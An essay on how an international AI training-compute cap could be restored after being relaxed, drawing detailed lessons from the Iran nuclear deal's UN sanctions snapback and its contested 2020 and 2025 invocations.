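# Snapback clauses for AI training limits: restoring a cap or halt after frontier training resumes

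## What a snapback clause is and where it would fit in an AI agreement

Several proposals for an international AI agreement would set a training cap, an upper limit on the computation used to train one AI model. Most people who propose such caps expect them to loosen or end once AI development looks safer, but that might happen too early. Suppose governments raise the cap, companies train much larger models, and two years later those models turn out to be dangerous. Going back to the old cap would normally take a new agreement, which any major power could refuse. A government would have an obvious reason to refuse if its companies had pulled ahead or its economy had come to rely on the larger models.

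A snapback clause allows a lifted restriction to return without a new negotiation. Before lifting the restriction, the parties agree on what triggers its return, who may start the process and what limit then applies. The best-known example, in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, brought back United Nations sanctions in September 2025.

A state that wants to restore a lifted training limit ordinarily needs the other states' consent, so the limit stays off if they disagree. Under a snapback clause, those states have consented in advance, so changing their minds later should not stop the limit from returning. How reliably this works depends on the drafting, above all on who can block the return.

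### Training compute and caps

Training a model adjusts its internal numbers through a very long series of arithmetic operations. The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from FLOPS, operations per second, which measures how fast a chip or data centre works. A training cap applies to the total, so a slow cluster running for a year and a fast one running for a week can hit the same limit.

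Governments worry about what a model can do, and the amount of computation used to train it is a proxy for that. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Developers have to plan and pay for computation, so inspectors can check it before the model exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for.

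Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Under their draft treaty of November 2025, states would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect.

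A training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on sixteen H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 989 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, and the standard unit of AI computing capacity is the "H100-equivalent". A run of 10^24 FLOP on the same sixteen chips would take about two years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10^24 FLOP, so the MIRI cap is below what developers were already using.

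The low cap leaves a margin for better training methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed cap becomes weaker over time. They propose restricting research into better training methods as well. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel meet regularly to revise the threshold.

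### Raising the cap in steps

Because a cap is a number, governments can raise it gradually. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, envisions a series of increases, each made when the parties find that an agreed condition holds. Between increases, they could see how the larger models behave before allowing even larger ones. Once the cap is too high to constrain anybody, the agreement has effectively ended. Finke uses "relaxation condition" for anything that triggers an increase, and "termination condition" for the special case that permanently ends the agreement.

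Scher and colleagues leave the details of the conditions open. Their possible conditions include a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with years of demonstrated success, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored development project. Finke would give a new organisation five years to propose conditions, which the signatories would then have to accept.

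Existing treaties offer little to copy. Finke surveyed how a range of them come to an end:

- on nuclear arms and missile defence, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty
- on other weapons, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922
- on the environment, the Paris Agreement and the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, with its Montreal Protocol

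None of these treaties sets conditions that would end it entirely once met. They mainly regulate what happens when a state wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. START, for instance, ran for fifteen years and let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It did not describe the conditions under which its limits would become unnecessary.

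So anyone drafting conditions for relaxing limits on AI training would be starting more or less from scratch and could easily get them wrong. Finke grades the candidates for accuracy, verifiability, respect for sovereignty and precedent, and none does well on all four. Progress in safety research and in society's general preparedness would track the real risk best, but it is harder to verify and has little precedent. An absence of AI-related accidents is easy to verify, but as Finke points out, it is far from clear that a period without accidents under a cap shows that training without the cap would be safe. Companies with money at stake would also work hard to satisfy whatever condition the treaty contained, whether or not the danger had gone.

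The best argument for a snapback clause is probably that governments have to decide whether to allow larger models based on what smaller ones have done, and some of those decisions will be mistakes. Finke's scheme has no clause for re-imposing a limit that the parties have raised.

### Withdrawal, expiry and stop orders

Treaties already contain devices that change obligations after signature, and people can easily take them for snapbacks.

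A right to withdraw lets a state drop its own obligations, whereas a snapback restores obligations on every party. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, for example, it freed itself from limits on its missile defences. Withdrawing is close to useless for a government that has just learned that large models are dangerous, because it can already stop its own companies and wants the other side's companies to stop too.

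An expiry date ends an arrangement on a fixed day, whatever has happened by then. If the agreement itself expires, as New START (the later American-Russian nuclear treaty) has done, its limits end. If only the permission for larger training runs expires, the old cap returns automatically, much as it would under a snapback, except that the date alone triggers it. A government that discovered a dangerous model three months into a two-year permission would have to wait another twenty-one months for the cap to return, and the cap would return on schedule even if nobody had discovered anything.

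Under the MIRI draft, an international technical body would monitor mid-sized training runs and could order a pause if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". An order to stop a single run differs from a snapback because it leaves the cap unchanged, so another developer may start a run of the same size the next day. The distinction is less clear for orders against a whole "class of training runs", which the draft also allows. An order against every run above the old cap would have nearly the same effect as a snapback while it lasted.

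### What existing AI proposals contain

A full snapback clause specifies what triggers the return of a limit, who may invoke it and which limit comes back. A few published AI proposals come close, but none appears to specify all three.

In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change the FLOP thresholds immediately where delay would pose a security risk. After a relaxation, that official could in principle restore the old threshold the same day. But the change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's governing council, where the United States and China each hold a veto, approved it. If the council disagreed, the looser rule would return, which is the opposite of how a snapback works. Scher and colleagues favor requiring consensus because it protects thresholds against short-term pressure to relax them, but it would equally protect a relaxed threshold against being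 tightened again.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers working above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits, and a network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks became unacceptable. The Existential Risk Observatory, the organisation behind the proposal, counts loss of control over AI among those risks. The institutes could therefore act even when no state had broken a rule, an important feature for a snapback. However, they would hold this power from the treaty's first day, and the proposal does not present it as a way to restore a cap that states have lifted.

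Other work concerns the physical capacity that any snapback would rely on. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines how governments could keep the ability to restrict training later if they came to believe that further development posed unacceptable risks. It assumes a regime like MIRI's, with monitored chips and close tracking of chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a "Compute Pause Button" that would stop training runs above a threshold through a combination of controls built into chips, supply-chain tracking and law. Such capacity makes it possible to restore a limit. A snapback clause tries to settle early the separate question of whether governments would agree to use it.

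A return can also run in the other direction, from a pause back to racing. In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies whether a pause like that could hold. In its model, if one country secretly resumes work and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own development, and that prospect helps deter cheating. But computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so a cheater needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's main worked example, the parties can sustain the pause for only 18.9 months. The threat of a return to racing may deter a rival from cheating, but it does nothing about models that are dangerous in themselves.

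Finke writes that the mechanism for weakening or ending an AI agreement has "received little attention". The mechanism for reversing a relaxation has received even less, so anyone designing a snapback clause has to work mostly from arms control, sanctions and first principles.

### The position in December 2026

No international cap on AI training exists, so there is nothing yet to relax or restore. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but it did not define how pacing would work. American and Chinese officials had planned a dialogue on AI for September.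 When their presidents met late that month, they agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents but made no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and independent checks.

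The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September, Bessent had said of limits on AI development, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress.

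### A running example

In a hypothetical case, two leading states have kept to a training cap of 10^24 FLOP, the figure in the MIRI draft. They conclude that it is safe to raise the cap to 10^26 FLOP. From the day they do so, called the resumption, training runs up to a hundred times larger are lawful. Companies in both countries build data centres for these runs and train models in them. A serious problem comes to light 24 months after the resumption. One state may have been secretly training above even the new cap, or both may have kept every rule and still produced dangerous models.

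A snapback clause lets whoever is entitled to act (the invoker) restore a limit by starting a procedure that both states accepted before training resumed. The restored limit might be 10^24 again, a lower cap or a complete halt. Without the clause, a state that wants to return to 10^24 has to persuade the other, which may have more to lose by then.

The figures, including the hundredfold step and the 24 months, are illustrative round numbers. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about twelve days for a run of 10^26 FLOP and under three hours for a run of 10^24. Real clusters are slower, but the larger run would still take about a hundred times as long. Data centres that companies build for the higher cap would remain after the old cap returned, and could exceed it within a day.

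## How the Iran nuclear deal's snapback was built and what happened when it was used

Between 2006 and 2010, the United Nations Security Council passed six resolutions to restrain Iran's nuclear programme. The Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, a process that can make fuel for power stations or, taken further, material for bombs. It also restricted Iran's trade in arms, missile technology and nuclear equipment. In July 2015, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran accepted tight limits on enrichment and close inspection. In exchange, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions.

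The UN Security Council endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. Under that resolution, the six older resolutions would end once inspectors confirmed that Iran had taken the first agreed steps, but they could return through snapback. The deal let Iran keep up to 300 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67%, while the older resolutions banned enrichment altogether. A snapback would therefore cancel the sanctions relief and also restore Iran's legal duty to stop enriching.

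### The reverse vote

An ordinary Security Council resolution needs votes from nine of the fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that this worried the governments negotiating with Iran. If Iran broke the deal, a single permanent member could block the resolution needed to impose new sanctions.

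After a complaint under the Iran deal, the Security Council votes on whether to continue sanctions relief, rather than on whether to reimpose sanctions. The earlier sanctions resolutions return unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member can therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, while a member that opposes the sanctions can vote for the resolution but can't use a veto to prevent their return. The sanctions also return if the resolution gets fewer than nine votes or the Council never votes.

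Paragraph 36 of the deal sets out a process for settling complaints before they reach the Council:

1. A participant refers its complaint to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Any participant can then pass the complaint to the foreign ministers, who have another 15 days. Alongside this or instead of it, either side of the dispute can ask for a non-binding opinion from an Advisory Board. Each side appoints one member of the board, and a third is independent.
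3. If the dispute continues, the Joint Commission considers the board's opinion for up to five days.
4. A complaining state that is still dissatisfied, and believes the problem amounts to "significant non-performance", can stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.

The participants can extend the 15-day periods for the commission and the ministers, but only by consensus. Without extensions, these stages take at most 35 days.

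Notifying the Council starts a 30-day period. Any Council member can put forward a draft resolution to continue the relief, and if none does within ten days, the Council's president must. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution by the end of the thirtieth day, the old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time. A complaint could therefore bring the sanctions back in about 65 days.

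The complaining state can halt the process by telling the Council that Iran has resolved the issue. Anyone else would need the Council to "decide otherwise" by passing an ordinary resolution, which any permanent member can veto. The complaining state does not have to prove its complaint. It is enough that it "believes" the problem constitutes "significant non-performance", a term that neither the deal nor the resolution defines. The Council expressed only an "intention" to take account of the views of the Advisory Board and the states involved.

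Companies considering business in Iran had to worry about a sudden return of sanctions, so paragraph 14 of Resolution 2231 protects contracts signed before sanctions return. It covers a contract only if the contract is consistent with the deal, with Resolution 2231 and with "the previous resolutions", which imposed the old sanctions. Read literally, this condition leaves little protection for business that those sanctions would have forbidden.

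Paragraph 37 of the deal and paragraph 13 of the resolution both record Iran's statement that it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". A government that used snapback to enforce the limits on Iran's programme therefore risked losing whatever limits remained.

The clause also had an end date. On 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, every provision of Resolution 2231 would end and the Council would close its file on Iran's nuclear programme. Under paragraph 9, this would not happen if the old sanctions had already come back.

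### The American attempt in 2020

President Trump took the United States out of the deal on 8 May 2018, although Iran was complying with it, and reimposed American sanctions. Two years later, his administration wanted to stop a UN arms embargo on Iran from expiring, but the Council refused to extend it. On 20 August 2020, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that the United States was invoking the snapback (Davenport, 2020, *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran*).

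Only a "JCPOA participant State" could trigger the snapback. The US Mission to the UN, in its *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, argued that the United States still qualified. Paragraph 10 of the resolution names the United States among the "JCPOA participants". The Council did not limit the right to states "currently" participating in the deal or to those performing their commitments. Paragraph 11 does add the word "State", which excludes the European Union. The Mission took this as evidence that the drafters had considered whom to exclude and had chosen to exclude no one else.

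They also argued that the deal was separate from the Security Council resolution. They said the deal was a political arrangement that any participant could stop carrying out without breaking international law, but that leaving it could not change the resolution's wording. Only the Council could do that, by passing another resolution.

Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members wrote to its president to say that the United States could not use the snapback after leaving the deal, according to The Iran Primer, a reference site on Iran. They included every Council member that was still in the deal. Statements by American officials in 2018 supported their position. Trump had declared that the United States was no longer a participant, and his national security adviser, John Bolton, had ruled out using the snapback "because we're out of the deal", according to the Arms Control Association's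 *Security Council Rejects Iran Arms Embargo Extension*. Bolton, who had left office by 2020, also opposed that year's attempt.

The wording of paragraph 10, read alone, gave the Americans a respectable case. But their reading would have let a state leave a deal and keep the power to punish the other side for breaking it, and few governments were going to accept that. No court ruled on the question. On 25 August, the Council's president for that month, Indonesia's ambassador Dian Triansyah Djani, announced that he was "not in the position to take further action" because the members did not agree.

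This exposed a weakness in the clause, which had no procedure for deciding whether a notice was valid. If the American notice was valid, the sanctions should have returned after 30 days whatever the Security Council's president did. In practice, the other members could refuse to recognise the notice as valid. Under a new administration, the US Mission to the UN withdrew the American letters in its *Letter dated 18 February 2021*.

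### The European invocation in 2025

Iran kept to the deal for a year after the American exit, then began reducing its compliance in May 2019. On 14 January 2020, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, referred the matter to the Joint Commission. The participants extended the timetable for discussion, indefinitely from 4 February, according to Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism*. Negotiations to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022 failed.

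By May 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was reporting that Iran had more than 8,400 kg of enriched uranium, against the deal's limit of 300 kg. Of this, 408.6 kg was enriched up to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during a twelve-day war, and Iran then suspended its cooperation with the IAEA.

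If France, Germany and the United Kingdom did nothing before 18 October 2025, the snapback clause would expire, and Russia or China could then veto any new sanctions. In July, the three countries offered to extend the deadline if Iran met certain conditions. Iran did not take up the offer, and on 28 August they notified the Security Council in their *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*. Each signed "individually" as a participant state, so the notice would presumably survive a successful challenge to one of them. The letter lists each of Iran's breaches with the IAEA report that documented it.

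The offer of an extension stayed open during the countdown to snapback. Nichols (2025), reporting for Reuters, described it as a delay of up to six months if Iran let inspectors resume their work, dealt with concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations. Iran's UN ambassador, Amir-Saeid Iravani, replied that these were "conditions that should be the outcome of the negotiations, not the starting point", according to The New Arab's *Europeans tell Iran offer on table to avoid sanctions*.

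On 9 September, Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement in Cairo on resuming cooperation. Russia and China took this as proof that diplomacy was working. France disagreed, saying that inspectors still had no access and that Iran would not reveal where some 450 kg of enriched uranium was.

No other Council member had put forward a draft to continue the sanctions relief, so South Korea, which held the presidency in September, did. In the vote on 19 September, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported the draft, nine members opposed it, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. The protection against vetoes still mattered, because Russia and China could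 have blocked an ordinary resolution to restore the sanctions.

On 26 September, Russia and China tried another way to avert the snapback, a resolution to extend the whole arrangement until 18 April 2026. The same four states voted in favour, the same nine voted against, and the same two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Several opponents objected that the extension required nothing specific of Iran. Slovenia, for example, wanted "precisely defined conditions".

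The old resolutions returned at 20:00 New York time on 27 September (midnight GMT). The day before, Russia's representative had told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." The G7 foreign ministers welcomed the resolutions' return.

### The dispute over whether the sanctions returned

Russia, China and Iran have several arguments that the European notice had no legal effect. One, which Russia's UN mission made in its *Letter dated 11 August 2025*, is that the resolution and the attached deal form a single legal text, so a state cannot notify the Council until its complaint has gone through every dispute stage in paragraph 36. In Russia's view this never happened, because the Joint Commission never decided to start the process.

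According to Russia, the participants had discovered in 2020 that the process could not start. Paragraph 36 contains time limits, but it does not explain what starts the process, when the days begin to count, whether they are calendar or working days, or how a complaint moves from one stage to the next. Russia maintained that the participants had to fill these gaps by consensus, and they never did. China's UN mission added in its *Letter dated 19 August 2025* that the Joint Commission could not work effectively once the United States had left.

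The E3 answered that they had started the process on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator, the EU's foreign policy chief, had publicly confirmed it the same day. The Joint Commission met on 26 February and several more times that year, including at ministerial level. Russia denies that those meetings were part of the dispute process. The British representative told the Council that a participant's notice was in any case "all that is required".

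The wording supports the Europeans' position. Paragraph 11 of the resolution, which is binding, requires only a notice, while paragraph 10 only "encourages" participants to use the dispute procedures. Under paragraph 37 of the deal, a notifying state should describe its "good-faith efforts" to exhaust the process, and the E3 described more than five years of them. Russia's argument about gaps also goes too far. If every participant had to agree on repairs before a complaint could start, Iran could have disabled the snapback permanently by withholding its agreement, which is hard to reconcile with a mechanism meant to prevent a veto. Still, the E3's account of those years includes no opinion from the Advisory Board. The American argument that the deal was separate from the resolution would have helped the E3 here, but Russia and China had never accepted it.

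Another objection was that the E3 had lost the right to complain. Russia cited the International Court of Justice's 1971 opinion on Namibia for the principle that a party cannot claim rights under an agreement while failing to fulfil its own obligations. The United States had broken the deal first. The Europeans had then failed to deliver the trade that Iran was due, and they kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift on 18 October 2023. Iran complied for a full year after the American exit and then reduced its compliance, as paragraphs 26 and 36 entitled it to do when the other side stopped performing. China said that restoring the sanctions without first addressing the American exit would be "unilateral punishment" of Iran.

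This is the most persuasive of the arguments on fairness. Iran had given up much of its programme for economic benefits that mostly vanished after 2018, through no breach of its own. The argument is weaker in law. Paragraph 11 does not make the right to complain depend on the complaining state's own record. The E3 also maintain that they "consistently upheld their commitments" and never left the deal, which distinguishes them from the United States in 2020. Even if Iran had a right to reduce its compliance, the Europeans may still have had a right to respond by restoring sanctions.

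The states also disagreed about whether Resolution 2231 had expired. China, Iran and Russia declared in their joint *Letter dated 18 October 2025* that the whole resolution had ended, along with the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme. France, Germany and the United Kingdom replied in their *Letter dated 20 November 2025* that the snapback had cancelled the expiry provision three weeks before 18 October. Whether the resolution expired depends entirely on whether the snapback notice was valid, because only a valid notice would have prevented it from expiring.

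Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) went further and denied that anyone at the UN could implement the sanctions. It argued that the September votes showed the Council had reached no consensus on the notice. It also argued that the UN Secretariat had no authority to announce that the old resolutions were back in force, and that only a new Council decision could revive the committee and expert panel that had overseen the sanctions. Iran pointed to the 121 states of the Non-Aligned Movement, which had called for the resolution to end on schedule.

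Iran's point about consensus is backwards, because under the reverse vote the Council had to agree to continue the sanctions relief, not to end it. Its point about authority is stronger in practice. No court was available to settle what the resolution meant, so its effect depended on how governments and officials behaved. The Secretariat sent out the notices needed to re-establish the sanctions and put the old lists of sanctioned people and companies back online. Russia and China continued to act as though the sanctions had not been restored.

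### Obstruction in 2025 and 2026

The 1737 Committee, made up of Security Council members, was supposed to administer the restored sanctions, and a panel of independent experts was supposed to investigate violations. In August 2025, before the snapback took effect, Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) said that Russia and China might block the committee, the panel and the choice of the committee's chair.

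The sanctions committee's posts were deadlocked for months, and the Security Council's members never agreed on experts for the panel, so it was never staffed. Sanctions committees decide by consensus, so one member can hold up almost any decision. France's representative complained at a United Nations meeting that two members had objected to adopting a quarterly report the committee produced in 2026.

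Russia and China also contested the Council's right to discuss the subject. According to the news outlet Iran International, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued at a December 2025 meeting that neither the Council nor the Secretariat still had a mandate on Iran. At later meetings, the two states called on members to vote against holding the discussion. Vetoes do not apply to such procedural votes, so two states alone can delay a meeting but cannot prevent it.

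Resolution 1929, however, had created the panel in 2010 for an initial period of one year, and that year began again when the snapback revived the resolution. The panel's mandate would expire on 26 September 2026 unless the Council renewed it by an ordinary resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed a US proposal to renew independent UN monitoring of the sanctions on Iran. The Council voted eleven in favour and two against, with two abstentions (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*). Russia told the meeting that the Council had nothing left to monitor because Resolution 2231 had expired the previous October (Anadolu 2026, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). The veto ended the monitoring mandate (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring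 of UN sanctions on Iran*).

The drafters had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the monitoring of compliance. Keeping the sanctions relief in September 2025 required a new resolution. Only four Council members supported keeping it, and the sanctions came back. Continuing the monitoring also required a new resolution, and it ended in September 2026 even though eleven members supported it.

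### Separating the clause from the strikes and the American exit

The clause restored the old resolutions over the opposition of two permanent members, which an ordinary resolution could not have done. Its practical effect is harder to judge, because the American exit from the deal in 2018 and the military strikes of June 2025 explain much of what happened before and after the resolutions were restored.

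Davenport predicted in August 2025 that the return of UN sanctions would have "little economic impact", because the American sanctions of 2018 had already ended nearly all the business that the deal permitted. The restored arms and missile restrictions did make some dealings illegal again, such as Iran's supply of drones to Russia, but Russia denies that those restrictions exist.

The American exit also probably explains most of the clause's failure to deter Iran, which exceeded one limit after another from 2019 to 2025 despite the threat of a snapback. The United States had already cut Iran off, so restoring UN sanctions threatened much less harm than it would have if Iran had still been trading freely under the deal. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a snapback would deter a state that was still enjoying the benefits of the relaxation.

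Inspectors lost their ability to monitor Iran's nuclear programme in stages, mostly before the snapback. Years earlier, Iran had stopped allowing the extra monitoring the deal required. By May 2025, the IAEA had lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The June strikes then led Iran to suspend its remaining cooperation. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the war began, but after the bombing it could no longer verify where that material was.

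The snapback did nothing to recover the uranium, and it may have made access harder to negotiate. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had warned that the European move would damage relations with the inspectors. But the 30-day deadline also put pressure on Iran to make some offer, and Iran signed the Cairo agreement before the deadline passed. Outsiders cannot tell whether Iran would have signed without the deadline, or would have conceded more without the threat.

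Davenport warned that in the worst case, Iran would respond to the snapback by leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and working towards a weapon, and that conflict would then probably break out again. War did return in 2026, but that does not show that the restored sanctions caused it, because Iran, Israel and the United States had already fought in June 2025, before anybody invoked the clause.

### What carries over to an AI clause

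The Council noted in paragraph 27 of Resolution 2231 that the deal should not set precedents for any other state or for international law. Its snapback is still the only one of its kind that governments have designed, invoked and contested to the end, and some of what they learned applies to subjects other than uranium.

The reverse vote worked as its designers intended. Under the MIRI draft treaty, either state in the running example could keep the higher cap in force merely by refusing to vote for the lower one. A rule like the reverse vote would have prevented this.

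However, a reverse vote protects only the decision it covers. In Iran's case, states could still obstruct the committee, the panel's membership and the panel's renewal. For an AI agreement, the equivalents would be the inspectors who check data centres, their budget and their access to records of training runs. If those needed fresh approval after the cap returned, a state that had failed to stop the cap could make it unenforceable by blocking that approval. Continuing the monitoring while the cap is relaxed would avoid some of this, because nobody would have to rebuild it.

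The disputes over whether snapback had been validly invoked began with gaps in the deal's text. In a sentence or two, the drafters could have stated whether a state that leaves the deal can still invoke the clause, and whether a complaint must go through the dispute stages before a notice counts. Clearer wording would have left Russia and Iran with a weaker case to put to other governments, though they would still have opposed the sanctions.

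No wording could solve the whole problem. Resolution 2231 put the old sanctions back into law automatically, but it could not make Russia or China apply them. Davenport pointed out before the snapback took effect that the Security Council has little power to compel states to carry out its resolutions, even binding ones.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Iran clause restrained one country, which was much weaker than those on the other side of the deal. When the sanctions returned, the E3 and the United States had to restrict their dealings with Iran but did not have to give up any nuclear programme of their own. An AI clause would bind both leading states, so a government that invoked it would shut down its own companies' largest training runs along with its rival's. That makes frivolous use less likely, but it also gives the government a reason to hesitate when the danger is real.

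Enforcing a restored AI cap would also be harder. Iran faced pressure from states with far larger economies and armies, and it still did not stop enriching uranium. If one of two AI superpowers ignored the cap, no stronger state could make it comply. Its rival's most obvious response would be to ignore the cap as well, leaving both training at the scale the clause was supposed to end. Russia and China could obstruct the sanctions on Iran as third parties, but in an AI agreement the state with the most to gain from obstruction could be the one whose data centres the inspectors need to enter.

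The Iran clause also worked only against Iran. Paragraph 10 lists Iran as a participant, so it could formally have sent a notice when the United States left the deal, but a notice could only restore the sanctions on Iran. Its remaining option was to stop meeting its own commitments. It began doing so in 2019, which gave the Europeans their grounds for a snapback in 2025. Two AI powers of similar strength would be unlikely to sign such a one-sided clause, because each would want one it could use if the other broke the agreement.

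Finally, the Iran clause could be used only in response to a breach. If both AI powers respected the higher cap and their models still turned out to be dangerous, a clause modelled on Resolution 2231 would not help, since there would be no "significant non-performance" to report. A hazard trigger, which responds to dangerous AI systems whether or not anybody has broken a rule, would at least avoid the argument about who broke the bargain first. But nobody has a measure of how dangerous an AI model is that is comparable to the figures the Europeans had in 2025. They could point to 8,400 kg of uranium against a limit of 300 kg, and Russia and China disputed those figures less than they disputed whether Iran's conduct was justified.

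## Deciding what the clause restores, and what it cannot undo

The Iran snapback restored six earlier Security Council resolutions unchanged. An AI clause could restore the old training cap in the same way, but by then developers would know how to get more out of the same amount of computation, and they would own models trained far above that cap. Before training resumes, the parties would have to decide which limit should return and what it should cover.

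### Four limits that could return

In the running example, the two states could simply restore the old cap of 10^24 FLOP, or choose a lower one to make up for better training methods. They could also freeze AI at the current frontier, so that nobody trains anything more advanced than the best existing models, or halt training altogether. No published proposal appears to work out what each choice would mean for the runs, models and research under way at the time. The simplest rules would be something like these:

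| Restored limit | Runs in progress | Saved checkpoints | Finished models | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cap, 10^24 FLOP | Stop once past 10^24 | No further training if already past 10^24 | Stay in use | Continues |
| Adjusted cap, below 10^24 FLOP | Stop once past the new figure | No further training if already past the new figure | Stay in use, but not to train smaller models | Work on more efficient training stops |
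| Freeze at the frontier | Finish only if the result would not beat the best existing model | Further training up to the frontier | Stay in use | Work on stronger models stops |
| Full halt | All stop | Sealed | Stay in use, unless the parties also ban running them | Anything that needs a training run stops |

During a training run, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in case something fails. Suppose a run has reached 6×10^25 FLOP when the old cap returns. If the cap counted only new operations, the developer could lawfully load the last checkpoint, train it for another 9×10^23 FLOP, and then repeat the process with the resulting model. The cap should therefore count all the computation used to produce a model, including the computation used for its earlier versions.

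The first three limits leave finished models in use. That is fine if one state broke the cap and the models are harmless. But if models trained with 10^26 FLOP turn out to be dangerous, the restored cap only stops companies from making more of them. Scher and colleagues let existing models stay in use under their draft treaty because they consider today's applications safe, and that assumption would then no longer hold.

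A full halt sets no numerical limit that better algorithms could undermine, although hidden training would still get easier every year. *The Closing Window* says that, as a last resort, states could power off their chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm the shutdown, but then nobody could use the existing models either. A halt on training alone needs monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use.

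### Why the old cap would protect less

If better algorithms and training data cut the computation required for a given level of ability by a factor of r each year, the cap that gives the same protection after t years is:

adjusted cap = old cap ÷ r^t

In the running example, t is 2. If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, a cap equivalent to the original 10^24 FLOP is about 1.1×10^23 FLOP. If it falls 10-fold a year, the equivalent is 10^22 FLOP.

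In the 10-fold case, if the states restored the old cap of 10^24 FLOP unchanged after two years, it would no longer limit models to their old level of capability. A run of that size would by then produce a model about as capable as one trained at the higher cap of 10^26 FLOP when training resumed.

The formula measures from when frontier training resumes. If the old cap had already been in force for several years, it would have weakened somewhat before the states raised it, so they should specify which year's level of protection they want to restore.

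### How fast the requirement falls

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares the two main ways of estimating r. In one, researchers choose a level of ability and measure the fall over time in the least computation any model has used to reach it. In the other, they fit a statistical model of how ability depends on computation and release date. Both methods are short of data, because companies often keep their training computation secret and benchmarks (standard tests of ability) quickly become too easy to separate the best models.

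The best-known estimate of algorithmic progress, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is about 3-fold a year. It uses models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes some gains from later stages. It measures a separate rate for each level of ability, with a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of almost 60-fold.

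The individual rates behind those figures range from about 2-fold to almost 30,000-fold, which is a good reason not to take any one of them literally. A critic in the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* suspected the result was due to two inefficiently trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Excluding both lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that point but still considered the method unreliable. The post's forecast for the next year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

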